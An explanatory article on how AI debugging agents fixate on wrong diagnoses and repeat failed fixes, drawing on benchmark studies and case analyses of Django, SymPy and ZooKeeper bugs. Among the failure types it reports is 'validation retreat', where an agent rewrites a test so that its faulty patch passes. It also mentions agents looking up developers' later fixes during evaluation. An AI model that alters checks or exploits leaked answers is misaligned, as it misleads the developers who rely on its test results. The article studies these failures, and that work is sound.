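# Why Autonomous Debugging Agents Fixate on Wrong Diagnoses and Repeat Failed Fixes

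## What does it look like when a debugging agent is stuck?

A debugging agent is a language model that tries to find and fix a fault in a program by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and seeing the result. Programmers tend to call an agent "stuck" when it settles on a wrong explanation of the fault and keeps working from it, or when it makes the same attempt over and over. Either failure can occur without the other, so an agent may keep repeating an attempt even when it has the right explanation.

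### How a debugging agent works

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that makes a convenient example and can be fixed in one line. Its `floatformat` filter prints a number with a chosen number of decimal places. Zíma, in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*, told the project's developers that the filter printed wrong digits. Given 42.12345678901234567890 and twenty places, it printed 42.12345678901234400000. Python's `Decimal` type stores these numbers exactly, but the filter first converted them to floats, the ordinary binary format, which keeps only about sixteen significant digits.

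An agent that receives this report and a copy of Django's code will typically work as follows:

1. It reads the issue report, which describes the symptom and may suggest a cause.
2. It searches the code for names from the report, here `floatformat`, and opens the files that match. The aim is localisation, which means finding the file, function or lines that contain the root cause. The root cause is the code or condition that produces the failure, and it may lie far from the place where the failure shows.
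3. It writes and runs a short script that reproduces the bug.
4. It edits the code.
5. It runs the script again, and usually the project's own tests. If something still fails, it returns to searching or editing.
6. It submits the change as a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

The order of a debugging agent's steps varies. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that its agent started with either a reproduction script or a search. From about the fifth turn, it mostly alternated between editing and running code, and went back to searching when the output raised something new. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with pipeline tools, which take a model through localisation, repair and validation in a fixed sequence. An agent chooses its next step after each result, so it can follow new evidence, but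 it can also keep repeating the same steps without making progress.

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs its actions, returns the results and sets the limits. In SWE-agent, the model writes a short passage of reasoning and one command at each step, and the harness executes the command and sends back the output. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at once, and its editor discards any edit that would introduce a major syntax error, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. A budget limit caps the steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time or money a run can use. For SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues set the limit at four dollars per run, after which the harness submitted whatever edits existed.

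The trajectory is the full record of one run: the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw. The context is the text the model can see when it chooses its next action, including the trajectory so far. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a study of coding agents at Meta, express the dependence as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, with Tₜ for the trajectory after step t, r for a piece of reasoning and a for an action, it reads:

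(rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ f( · | Tₜ, u, m)

The model draws its next reasoning and action from a probability distribution f, which depends on the trajectory, any new user message u, and m, which covers the standing instructions and tool descriptions. The harness then runs the action and appends the result to the trajectory. An early guess therefore stays in the input to later choices unless something removes it.

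Harnesses remove some material from the context because long contexts cost money and a model can process only a limited amount of text. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each but keeps the history of plans and actions. In a long run, the model may therefore still have its own conclusion in context after the output that led to it is gone.

### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the research on stuck agents relies on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues in Python projects. The Django bug above is one of them, listed as django-15863 after the number of the code change that fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the original code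 and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is included to catch anything the patch breaks.

The 500 issues come from the original 2023 SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. Some of those tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

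The filter was imperfect. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI later audited 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix with a different function name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores in February 2026.

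Researchers therefore can't conclude from a failed task alone that the agent misunderstood the bug, and they can't tell from a pass or a fail whether it went in circles. They have to read the trajectories to find that out, and the benchmark remains useful because so many agents have left trajectories on the same 500 problems.

### Misdiagnosis fixation

Misdiagnosis fixation means continuing to work from a wrong hypothesis about a bug's cause when the available evidence should have led the agent to reconsider. A wrong hypothesis alone is not fixation, because wrong hypotheses are an ordinary part of debugging.

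Liu and colleagues describe a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. In the task sympy-12420, the program crashed in `radsimp.py` when a function tried to take the first element of an empty tuple (a tuple is a fixed list of values). The agent patched `radsimp.py` to handle the error. The root cause was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which had passed the empty tuple along, and the proper fix was a check in the calling function. Python's error report lists the chain of calls that led to a crash, so the agent could have inspected the caller. A patch at the crash site also leaves open why the tuple was empty. Liu and colleagues class the case as a failure of localisation, in which the agent followed the error report to the wrong file. They describe no repeated command or edit.

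*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that held on to a mistake, although its task was system configuration rather than repair. The agent had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It began its first command with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the reply "sudo: not found". That message means only that the program is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It got the same message on each of the next three steps and still didn't change its conclusion. Eventually it created the directory inside its own home folder and checked the settings there. The output showed a path under `/root`, the administrator's home folder, which is a strong sign that the agent had administrator rights from the start.

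In another run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed silently at step 2. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote page after page in the wrong directory until step 23, when Git returned the error "not a git repository". The mistake was careless and ruined the run, but no error message contradicted the agent for most of that time, so it is better called an unchecked assumption. It would have become fixation if the agent had kept to the assumption after step 23.

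### Retry loops

An agent is in a retry loop when it repeats the same or nearly the same action or fix without gaining new information. To find loops in daily use, Nanda and colleagues look for signs such as three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row, or repeated edits to one file, with little or no progress. In one of their examples, an agent keeps reading an unchanged file whose contents are already in its context.

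On the Django bug, an agent got stuck in a loop without misdiagnosing the problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two attempts to fix the bug, both in the SWE-agent harness. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task in 37 actions. GPT-4, a much older model, took 36 actions. It found the correct file, then edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's test suite. The diagnosis was hardly in doubt, since Zíma's report had already traced the error to the conversion from `Decimal`. GPT-4 struggled to write a change that Python could parse, and SWE-agent discards invalid edits, so each rejected attempt left the file unchanged. Yang and colleagues had already described this pattern in 2024, reporting that models edit one snippet repeatedly, usually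 after a slip such as wrong indentation or an extra parenthesis.

Loops can run far longer than that. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which the agent issued 183 text-replacement commands on one file, `utils.py`. All of them failed, and the run ended when it reached its cost limit. An agent can even loop after making a correct repair. In an example from *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-4.1 made the right one-line change to Django at step 6, and the relevant tests passed at step 43. It then kept reading the same directories for 57 more steps, the last five with identical output. The whole run used 2.62 million tokens.

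An agent can also combine the failures, as the `sudo` case partly does. When Zhao and colleagues sorted failed runs by what the agent did after its decisive mistake, they separated "repairs the wrong problem" from "keeps repeating the same approach". An agent that repairs the wrong problem may try a different fix every time, each plausible on its own but all addressing the same wrong cause. So varied actions are weak evidence of progress. The distinction also matters in practice, because a program that counts identical commands would catch the 183 replacements but miss sympy-12420, and a prompt to reconsider the cause would have done little to fix GPT-4's indentation.

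### Persistence, revision and early stopping

Hard bugs take many attempts, so an agent that fails repeatedly may be working as it should. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on astropy-13579, a bug in an astronomy library. Each took 32 steps. An agent using Kimi K2 explored the code, tried a series of failing patches and finally reached a passing test. An agent using GPT-4 started patching at step 1 and alternated between patches and runtime errors to the end. Partway through, both runs would have shown failing patches, so neither the length of a run nor the number of failures is enough to distinguish persistence from a loop.

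A better sign is whether the agent learns from its failures. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, uses a second language model to judge whether a suspicious run is really stuck. Its instructions define an agent as "stuck" when its edits, tests or failures keep recurring in the same form, the tests come no closer to passing, and more of the same seems unlikely to help. The judge should not call the agent stuck if it sees any of three signs of real progress: changing failures, a narrowing problem or new hypotheses. These criteria are sensible but fallible. An agent can carefully narrow its search inside the wrong file. Liu and colleagues describe "blind strategy switching", in which an agent drops its approach after one failed attempt and jumps to an unrelated one. Such an agent produces many new hypotheses but learns little from any of them.

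A wrong guess that the agent later corrects is not fixation either. Successful debugging depends on belief revision, which means changing one's confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% recovered from at least one error, so an evaluator who counted every error as a sign of being stuck would misclassify most of them.

An agent may also stop too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "premature handoff" when an agent asks for outside help before it has gathered enough evidence or tried a reasonable recovery. Liu and colleagues observed that an agent may misread a failing test as a success and submit a broken patch. An agent may even give up a correct fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the best-performing agent did so partway through django-15098, which needed a two-line fix that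 none of 19 agents managed.

Retries need the same care, because running the same command again can produce new information. When a programmer edits the code and reruns a test, the test runs on different code. Conditions outside the code can change as well. Chen and colleagues built test cases with temporary faults, such as a Git command that fails once and then works. The agent should retry in these cases, and one that asks for help at the first error has stopped too soon. If an import fails because a software package is missing, the agent can try to install it. But if the installation also fails and there is no offline alternative, further attempts will not help.

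Rerunning a flaky test, which can pass or fail at random on the same code, is useful at first but can turn into a loop. Suppose a test fails by chance in one run out of ten, independently each time. After one failure, chance is a plausible explanation, and a rerun helps distinguish it from a real bug. Chance alone would produce two failures in a row once in a hundred attempts, and three in a row once in a thousand. After three failures, the agent has good reason to believe the bug is real, and it would learn almost nothing from a fourth run on unchanged code.

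## How often do debugging agents get stuck?

There is no agreed rate for how often debugging agents get stuck. Estimates depend heavily on the model and the method: some researchers count repeated commands, and others read trajectories by hand. Loops are easier to count than fixation on a wrong diagnosis because they show up in the list of actions. To identify fixation, a researcher also has to work out what the agent believed and when the evidence should have changed its conclusion. Most studies instead rely on indirect signs, such as the length of failed runs or whether the agent edited the right file.

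### Failures labelled by hand

Liu and colleagues started with public records of three tools that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed pipeline. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and each solved about half the tasks. At least one tool failed on 329 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers picked 150 of those 329 at random.

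Two annotators read 50 OpenHands runs to draw up a list of failure types. Four annotators then labelled the 150 issues, with two people working independently on each. They recorded the type of failure, its apparent cause and the step at which it became decisive. To check how far the annotators agreed, Liu and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

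Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 across pairs of annotators. If two annotators would agree on 20% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that they actually agreed on 80%. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, though annotators still disagreed on a noticeable minority of cases.

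The annotators found 342 failures in the 150 issues, or more than two per issue. They sorted the failures into 25 subcategories, which cover finding the fault, repairing it, and testing and revising the repair. The subcategory closest to a retry loop is "non-progressive iteration", in which an agent repeatedly edits the same piece of code and its patches differ only in trivial ways, such as a renamed variable. Another is "blind strategy switching", in which an agent jumps to an unrelated approach after one failure. This can leave pieces of incompatible fixes in the code.

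Other subcategories describe agents that go wrong without repeating themselves. In "validation retreat", the agent changes a test so that its faulty patch will pass. On django-16454, for instance, the agent rewrote its test script and argued that the new version would "better match real Django usage". In "context amnesia", the agent forgets its goal or the current state of the code, and may try to edit text it has already replaced.

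Liu and colleagues classify many of the wrong diagnoses as localisation failures, meaning failures to find the fault. In scikit-learn-25102, a bug in a machine-learning library, the bug report suggested a detailed but mistaken fix. The tool followed the suggestion and edited code that packages the library's output, but the root cause was in code that converted the input too early. Because this label doesn't show whether the agent later saw evidence against its diagnosis, the localisation failures include ordinary mistakes as well as fixation.

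About half of the tasks that each agent failed involved a failure in testing and revising (49.1% for OpenHands and 51.7% for Tools + Claude). For OpenHands, such failures became more common as tasks got harder, rising from 27% on tasks that a person could fix within 15 minutes to 64% on tasks that would take at least an hour. These figures also include tests that would not run and results that the agent misread, so they are upper limits on the share of failed tasks that involved a loop. OpenHands failed 47% of all tasks, so at most about 23% of its runs both contained a loop and ended in failure. Liu and colleagues did not label successful runs, some of which may also have contained loops.

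They attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the software environment. The 65% includes tools that followed a misleading keyword as well as agents that kept repeating a failing approach, so it is not the share of agents that got stuck. For example, the issue for pylint-6386, a bug in a tool that checks Python code, mentioned a "verbose" option. Searches for that word led to a file of option settings, but the bug was in three other files that process command-line arguments.

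### Long runs and hard tasks

Failed runs tend to be long. In Liu and colleagues' data, 80% of OpenHands' successes took no more than 25 rounds of interaction, while 80% of its failures took up to 54. When flawed reasoning led an agent into a persistent loop, failed issues took 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones on average.

Other researchers report smaller gaps. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found that failed runs were longer for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Both studies include the same public OpenHands runs that Liu and colleagues used, and both found that the failed runs were about 1.8 times as long as the successful ones on SWE-bench Verified. The 3.5-times figure applies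 to failures that involve persistent loops, not to failed runs in general.

Length is also a poor measure of being stuck because hard tasks take longer. Every agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study used more steps on the tasks that fewer agents could solve. Agents also fail more often on those tasks, so failed runs would be longer on average even if no agent got stuck. To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison the pattern reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

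This comparison also has a weakness, because the successful and failed runs on a task come from different agents. The agents that solve more tasks tend to read more code before their first edit and spend more of their steps on testing, which could make their runs longer whether or not the other agents were looping. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent for each task, so they could not compare an agent's successes with its failures on the same task. Their results are evidence against using step count to measure looping, but some long failures are still loops.

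Failed runs use a lot of computing, whatever the reason they fail. In the same data, agents used 12.4% of all the computing on 55 tasks that none of them solved.

### Repeated commands

Counting repetitions is a more direct approach. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) described a way to create training tasks by planting bugs in working code. They trained an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 successful trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared the two models' behavior on SWE-bench Verified.

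More than 25% of the open model's runs used the same command at least ten times in a row, compared with fewer than 4% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs whose longest streak was ten had an 89% chance of failure, while the open model failed about 60% of tasks overall. Many runs continued until they reached a limit of 75 steps or two dollars. Such limits ended 53% of the open model's failed runs, often before it had edited any of the program's code. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, the same model had the largest difference in length between failed and successful runs, with failures more than twice as long as successes.

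The count ignores a command's arguments, so opening ten different files scores the same as opening one file ten times. Commands that display part of a file made up 73% of the longest sequences, and at least some of them must have shown the model new text. The harness also removed older outputs from the context, so the model may have had to reopen files to see them again. The 25% therefore includes some runs in which the model was gaining information. It also leaves out loops that alternate between two commands, such as editing and testing.

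Repetition may be a symptom of a task the model can't solve. Yang and colleagues changed the harness so that it warned the model about repeated commands and, if the warning failed, drew new responses until the model chose a different command. Repetition dropped sharply, but the share of solved tasks fell slightly, from 40.2% to 38.4%.

Agents can also repeat themselves and still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles*, a November 2026 study of tasks other than code repair, counts a step as repeated when the agent takes the same action in the same state for at least the third time. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 44 of 134 runs contained a repeated step, and 14 of those 44 succeeded. On MapReader, another set of tasks, 64 of 100 runs contained one, and only three of those 64 succeeded. Repetition seems to predict failure much more strongly on some tasks than on others.

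*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared how different families of models fail. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent has to update a Python project from one release to the next, a much larger job than fixing a single bug. The developers' own changes covered 21 files on average. A language model, GPT-5-mini, classified each failed run in the SWE-agent harness by its main reason for failure, using a list that included "stuck in loop".

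The older OpenAI models o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had more trouble with looping or giving up early than GPT-5 did. DeepSeek-R1 also looped often. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading or ignoring the instructions, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder mostly understood the task but wrote incorrect code.

These labels are less well supported than Liu and colleagues' because Le and colleagues had not yet checked them against human judgement. The judge also had to choose the single most fundamental reason for each failure. If an agent misunderstood the task and then kept repeating the same steps, the judge might have recorded only the misunderstanding. With just 48 tasks, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

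### The right file but the wrong cause

We can learn little about wrong diagnoses from counts of repeated commands. Majgaonkar and colleagues checked how well agents located bugs by comparing the agents' patches with the developers' fixes. They report that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, agents identified the right files in 72% to 81% of failed runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 59% to 67%, so at least a third of the failed patches there missed a file that the developers had changed.

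A run counted as a match if its final patch changed every file that the developers had changed. An agent that read the right file but didn't edit it would count as a miss. A match doesn't show that the agent understood the bug, since a file can contain many functions. On SWE-bench Verified, only 14% to 16% of failed patches changed all the same functions as the developers. This low rate is weak evidence of misdiagnosis, because only 28% to 32% of successful patches did so either, and programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

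Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, even though each task needed at most ten changes in a single file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the tasks. In ten of the 12 tasks, the failure came from fixing the problem at the wrong level of the program.

One of these tasks, matplotlib-23476, involves a bug in the charting library Matplotlib. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. It then saved the doubled value with the figure, so the setting doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded it. The agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code. The developers' three-line fix restored the original value before saving. Mehtiyev and Assunção chose these 12 tasks because every agent had failed them, so ten out of 12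 is not an estimate of how common such mistakes are in general.

Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a clearer case of fixation. In sympy-12236, SymPy gave the wrong answer when dividing polynomials. An agent called Prometheus attributed the error to the way a function handled symbols. Its changes caused recursion errors, which occur when a function calls itself too many times, so it added more code to handle them. It went through several cycles of reasoning and testing but never reconsidered its original hypothesis. OpenHands pursued a similar idea and patched a series of increasingly unrelated errors, while SWE-agent focused on the division itself and solved the task. The researchers examined only a small sample of runs in this depth, so the case shows that fixation happens but not how often.

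### Different definitions of a loop

Even researchers who set out to count the same thing can get opposite results, because they define repetition differently. *DeLoop* (2026) uses a strict definition, which compares each step t with every earlier step i:

sₜ = 1 if (aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

Here, a is a tool call with its arguments, ignoring formatting differences, and o is its result. A step is a repeat when s equals 1. Making the same call again doesn't count as a repeat if it returns a new result. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The last two searches count as repeats.

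*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) counts "consecutive repeated failures". A failure counts only if the agent's previous action was the same command and also failed. The table below applies the three definitions to invented runs.

| What the agent does | Yang and colleagues | *DeLoop* | Badertdinov and Golubev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens ten different files in a row | A sequence of ten | No repeats | No repeated failures |
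| Makes ten different edits and gets identical output from the same failing test after each | No sequence longer than one | Nine repeats | No repeated failures |
| Runs the same failing command ten times in a row, with the same result | A sequence of ten | Nine repeats | Nine repeated failures |

The run with ten edits is the hardest to classify. If the edits are trivial variations on one idea, the agent is in a retry loop, and only the definition in *DeLoop* counts it as one. But if each edit tests a different possible cause, each failure is evidence against that cause, and the same definition would count productive debugging as repetition. A researcher would have to read the edits to tell which it was.

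### Newer models

Most of these figures come from old models. Liu and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Yang and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an open model built on Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o and o3 are also several generations behind. Newer models, some of which researchers studied in the second half of 2026, may loop at different rates.

In *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), Shu, Chong and colleagues analysed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified by agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. They used fixed rules to detect patterns such as search loops, in which an agent keeps searching without moving on. Of the patterns they tested, search loops were the most stable sign that a task was hard. The researchers treat these loops as clues about difficulty across many runs, and do not claim that a loop explains why a particular run failed. They also found that an agent's choice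 of function was a better indicator of success than its choice of file, which indicated little.

Even successful runs varied widely in the study. On pytest-7982, a bug in a Python testing tool, an agent using Opus 4.6 reached the fix in 10 steps without a failed action. An agent using GLM-5 also fixed the bug, but it took 49 steps, with repeated failures.

Badertdinov and Golubev studied a far larger collection of 143,209 runs by 117 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides repeated failures, they measured the "unproductive tail", which is the number of actions after the agent's last successful edit to the program or its last passing test, whichever came later. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. From the lowest level to the highest, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, but the tail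 became half an action shorter. More than half of the extra actions involved exploring or reading code. At the highest level, the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs, up from 12.7% at the lowest.

The tail is a narrow measure, however, because each successful edit resets it. An agent that keeps rewriting a wrong fix will therefore have a short tail. Badertdinov and Golubev checked how accurately their software labelled individual actions, but that check did not cover its counts of repeated failures or unproductive tails. They also did not examine the models' reasoning, so their data can't show whether an agent held on to a wrong diagnosis.

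Solve rates can't replace these measurements, because agents with similar solve rates can work differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the two agents differed reliably on at least three of six measures of how they worked, which included repeated failures and the unproductive tail. When the researchers split one agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed on that many measures less than 1% of the time.

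## Why do agents settle on a wrong cause?

Debugging agents often settle on a wrong cause because the bug report, which usually describes only the symptom, leads them to the wrong part of the program. They find a plausible explanation there before looking anywhere else. There is good evidence that the first clue affects where agents look. It is less clear why they stay there, because most studies show only that early commitment and wrong answers occur together.

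### How the first clue narrows the search

A large program has far more code than an agent can read, so the agent usually starts with a few files that match words from the bug report. It then searches for the function and variable names it finds in those files. If the first files are the wrong ones, later searches tend to stay near them, and the context gradually fills with material about that part of the program.

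Two of the earlier cases began this way. The report for scikit-learn-25102 contained a mistaken suggestion, and pylint-6386 involved a misleading keyword. Users describe what they see, and programmers may have used different words in the code that causes it.

A stack trace, the list of function calls that led to a crash, only shows where the program failed, though it looks like firmer evidence because the program produced it. The agent in sympy-12420 patched the wrong file for this reason. A trace can mislead in the same way when a program runs on several machines, because bad data can cross the network before anything crashes.

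### DistDebug-Bench

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents diagnose bugs when the bug reports contain different clues. The benchmark has 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems (programs that run on many machines and coordinate over a network), including Kafka, Kubernetes and ZooKeeper.

The agent receives the bug report, any attached logs or stack traces, and the code from before the fix. It has to name the file, function and line numbers of each block of code that caused the failure, but it doesn't repair anything. Three annotators produced the answer key by studying the developers' fix for each bug, independently marking the smallest pieces of faulty code, and then resolving their differences. The key has 219 blocks with a median length of four lines. Almost half of the bugs involve more than one block.

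The main score is block coverage. For one attempt at one bug, it is:

block coverage = labelled blocks that the diagnosis reaches / all labelled blocks for the bug

An agent that finds one of two labelled blocks therefore scores 50%. The scoring allows a tolerance of five lines, so small errors in line numbers don't lose credit. Jiang and colleagues average the scores from three attempts at each bug, then average across the 120 bugs. Because an agent could raise its coverage by blaming large amounts of code, they also report block precision, the share of named blocks that are correct.

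OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest block coverage, at 72.6% (95% confidence interval 65.7% to 79.3%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly level at 71.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 86.1% of the right files, so it sometimes found the right file but missed the faulty lines. Its block precision was 46.0%, so more than half of the blocks it blamed were not in the answer key.

Coverage depended heavily on what the bug report contained. GPT-6 Astra reached 94.8% on the 16 bugs whose reports named a faulty method (a function that belongs to a class) but had no usable stack trace. It reached 65.6% on the 42 bugs, out of 120 in total, whose reports had no stack trace and named none of the faulty methods, files or classes.

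Stack traces often pointed to the wrong place. Only 45 of the bugs had a usable stack trace. The first entry from the project's own code was in a faulty file in 13 of these, nearby in six, and in a different component in the other 26.

A misleading stack trace may be worse than none. For seven bugs, the stack trace started in the wrong component and the report named no faulty code. GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, reached 14.3% coverage on these bugs, compared with 44.9% on bugs whose reports neither included a stack trace nor named any faulty code. However, seven bugs is a small sample, and a fault that crosses components may be harder to diagnose whatever the report contains.

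The larger comparison has the same problem. A user who can name the faulty method may have done part of the diagnosis, or may have an easier bug. The gap between 94.8% and 65.6% may therefore reflect differences in the difficulty of the bugs as well as in the clues.

In a small pilot, Jiang and colleagues took six bugs for which they had both a good and a bad diagnosis, and gave a repair agent the good one, the bad one or neither. The agent edited a labelled block in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis and 0 of 18 with the bad one. The good diagnosis clearly helped, but the difference between two and zero is too small to show that the bad one did harm. A controlled experiment on anchoring, covered under "Why does a failed fix not change the agent's mind?", is a more direct test.

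Most of the low scores seem to come from wrong diagnoses. The researchers examined 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses with zero coverage and found that 16 were wrong or incomplete. The other four explained the failure correctly but placed the cause at a different point in the chain of events. In early runs, some agents looked up the fix in the project's later history, which could have inflated their scores. The researchers removed that history and reran any attempt in which the hidden bug number turned up.

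Whether an agent finds the right cause can depend as much on the route it takes as on its ability. For 16 bugs, GPT-5.5 found every labelled block in only one or two of its three attempts. Small differences at the start may be enough to cause this inconsistency. For 29 of the 120 bugs, GPT-5.4 did not start with the same source file in all three attempts. In two ZooKeeper bugs, the trajectories show where attempts by the same model diverged.

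### ZooKeeper-2845

ZooKeeper keeps identical copies of a small set of shared data on several servers. One server is the leader and the others follow it. A majority of the servers, called a quorum, must accept each change. Every server logs changes to its disk and sometimes saves a snapshot of the whole database.

In ZooKeeper-2845, one server ended up with data that the others lacked. Apache ZooKeeper's bug report describes how this can happen with three servers, A, B and C, where C is the leader:

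1. C receives a request to create an entry called Node N and writes the change to its own log.
2. A and B restart before C can send them the change.
3. A and B form a new quorum without C, and B becomes leader.
4. C rejoins and compares its database with B's. The copy in C's memory doesn't include the change yet, so the two appear to match and B has nothing to correct.
5. C restarts and replays its log, which creates Node N. A and B still don't have it.

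The root cause was an earlier attempt to make ZooKeeper faster. Servers used to clear their databases before electing a leader and then read them back from disk. With a large database, a new quorum could take well over five minutes to form, according to Apache ZooKeeper's record of that problem, so the developers changed the code to keep the database in memory. If C had reloaded its data from disk, it would have found the logged change, and its difference from B would have been visible at step 4.

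The code that kept the database in memory was in `ZooKeeperServer.shutdown`, in the `server` directory. But the bug report is mostly about elections and quorums, and Jiang and colleagues found that agents often narrowed their search early on to the `server/quorum` subdirectory. After that, their keyword searches could not return `ZooKeeperServer.java`, whatever keywords they used.

In two attempts at the same bug, GPT-5.3-Codex started by searching for terms related to the retained database. In one, it then read the code that loads the database and synchronises the servers, and attributed the bug to the synchronisation. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", which led it to the right function.

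The report was accurate, and its title attributes the inconsistency to the retained database. The agent that failed had this clue but followed the part of the description about the symptom. The agent's explanation was partly reasonable, since the servers did fail to notice the mismatch when they synchronised. One excerpt from the answer key also lists a second faulty block in the quorum directory, in a function that looks up the server's last logged change. An agent that stayed in that directory could have found part of the problem and still missed the code that kept the old database.

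### ZooKeeper-3769

In the second case, both the successful and the failed runs opened the log that contained the decisive evidence. The Apache ZooKeeper bug report *fast leader election does not end if leader is taken down* concerns a cluster of three servers. When the user stopped server 3, the leader, the other two never finished electing a new one. The user thought server 1 wasn't receiving messages from server 2, asked whether a known bug, ZooKeeper-3756, could be responsible, and attached a log from each server.

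Szalay-Beko, the developer who took on the bug, also began with the missing messages. He saw that server 1 never received server 2's votes. He then found an error in server 1's log from 11:16:16, almost a minute before the user stopped the leader at 11:17:14. The thread that receives election messages had crashed with a `BufferUnderflowException`, which means the program tried to read more data than a message contained. Server 1 could no longer process votes, but nobody would notice until the next election. He suspected that server 3 had sent an incomplete message, though he didn't yet know why.

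Jiang and colleagues compare two attempts at this bug by Hunyuan3, a model from Tencent. In the failed attempt, the agent searched the logs for election states and notifications. The results led it to `QuorumCnxManager`, the code that manages connections between servers, and it diagnosed a problem with message delivery. In the better attempt, it searched the same logs for "ERROR", "Exception" and the name of the receiving thread. It found the crash and then the faulty code in `FastLeaderElection.java`.

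In the failed attempt, the agent based its searches on a guess about the cause. If an agent searches only for election messages, it will see only election messages, which can easily fit a theory about elections. A search for any error doesn't depend on a theory, so it can turn up a cause the agent hasn't thought of. The log from server 1 was only 48 kilobytes, so length alone doesn't explain the miss, but the next section shows that long logs can also cause problems.

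The user's suggestion may have contributed to the wrong diagnosis. The log lines in Apache ZooKeeper's record of ZooKeeper-3756 come mostly from `QuorumCnxManager`, the same code that the agent blamed in its failed attempt. But the user's description of missing notifications could have led the agent there even without the suggestion. The stack trace in server 1's log would have been a better guide because it pointed directly to the faulty code.

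### How often agents recover from a bad start

Jiang and colleagues call the general pattern "tunnel vision" and tried to measure it. They looked at 124 runs in which they could identify the first two source files the agent opened. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if its final diagnosis included neither of those files. Only 26 runs (21%) qualified.

The figure seems to show that agents rarely change direction, but an agent that starts in the right file has no reason to change. Such a run also counts as having no recovery. Splitting the runs by outcome shows how much this matters:

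| Outcome | Kept at least one of the first two files in the diagnosis | Late recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Unsuccessful | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| All runs | 98 | 26 | 124 |

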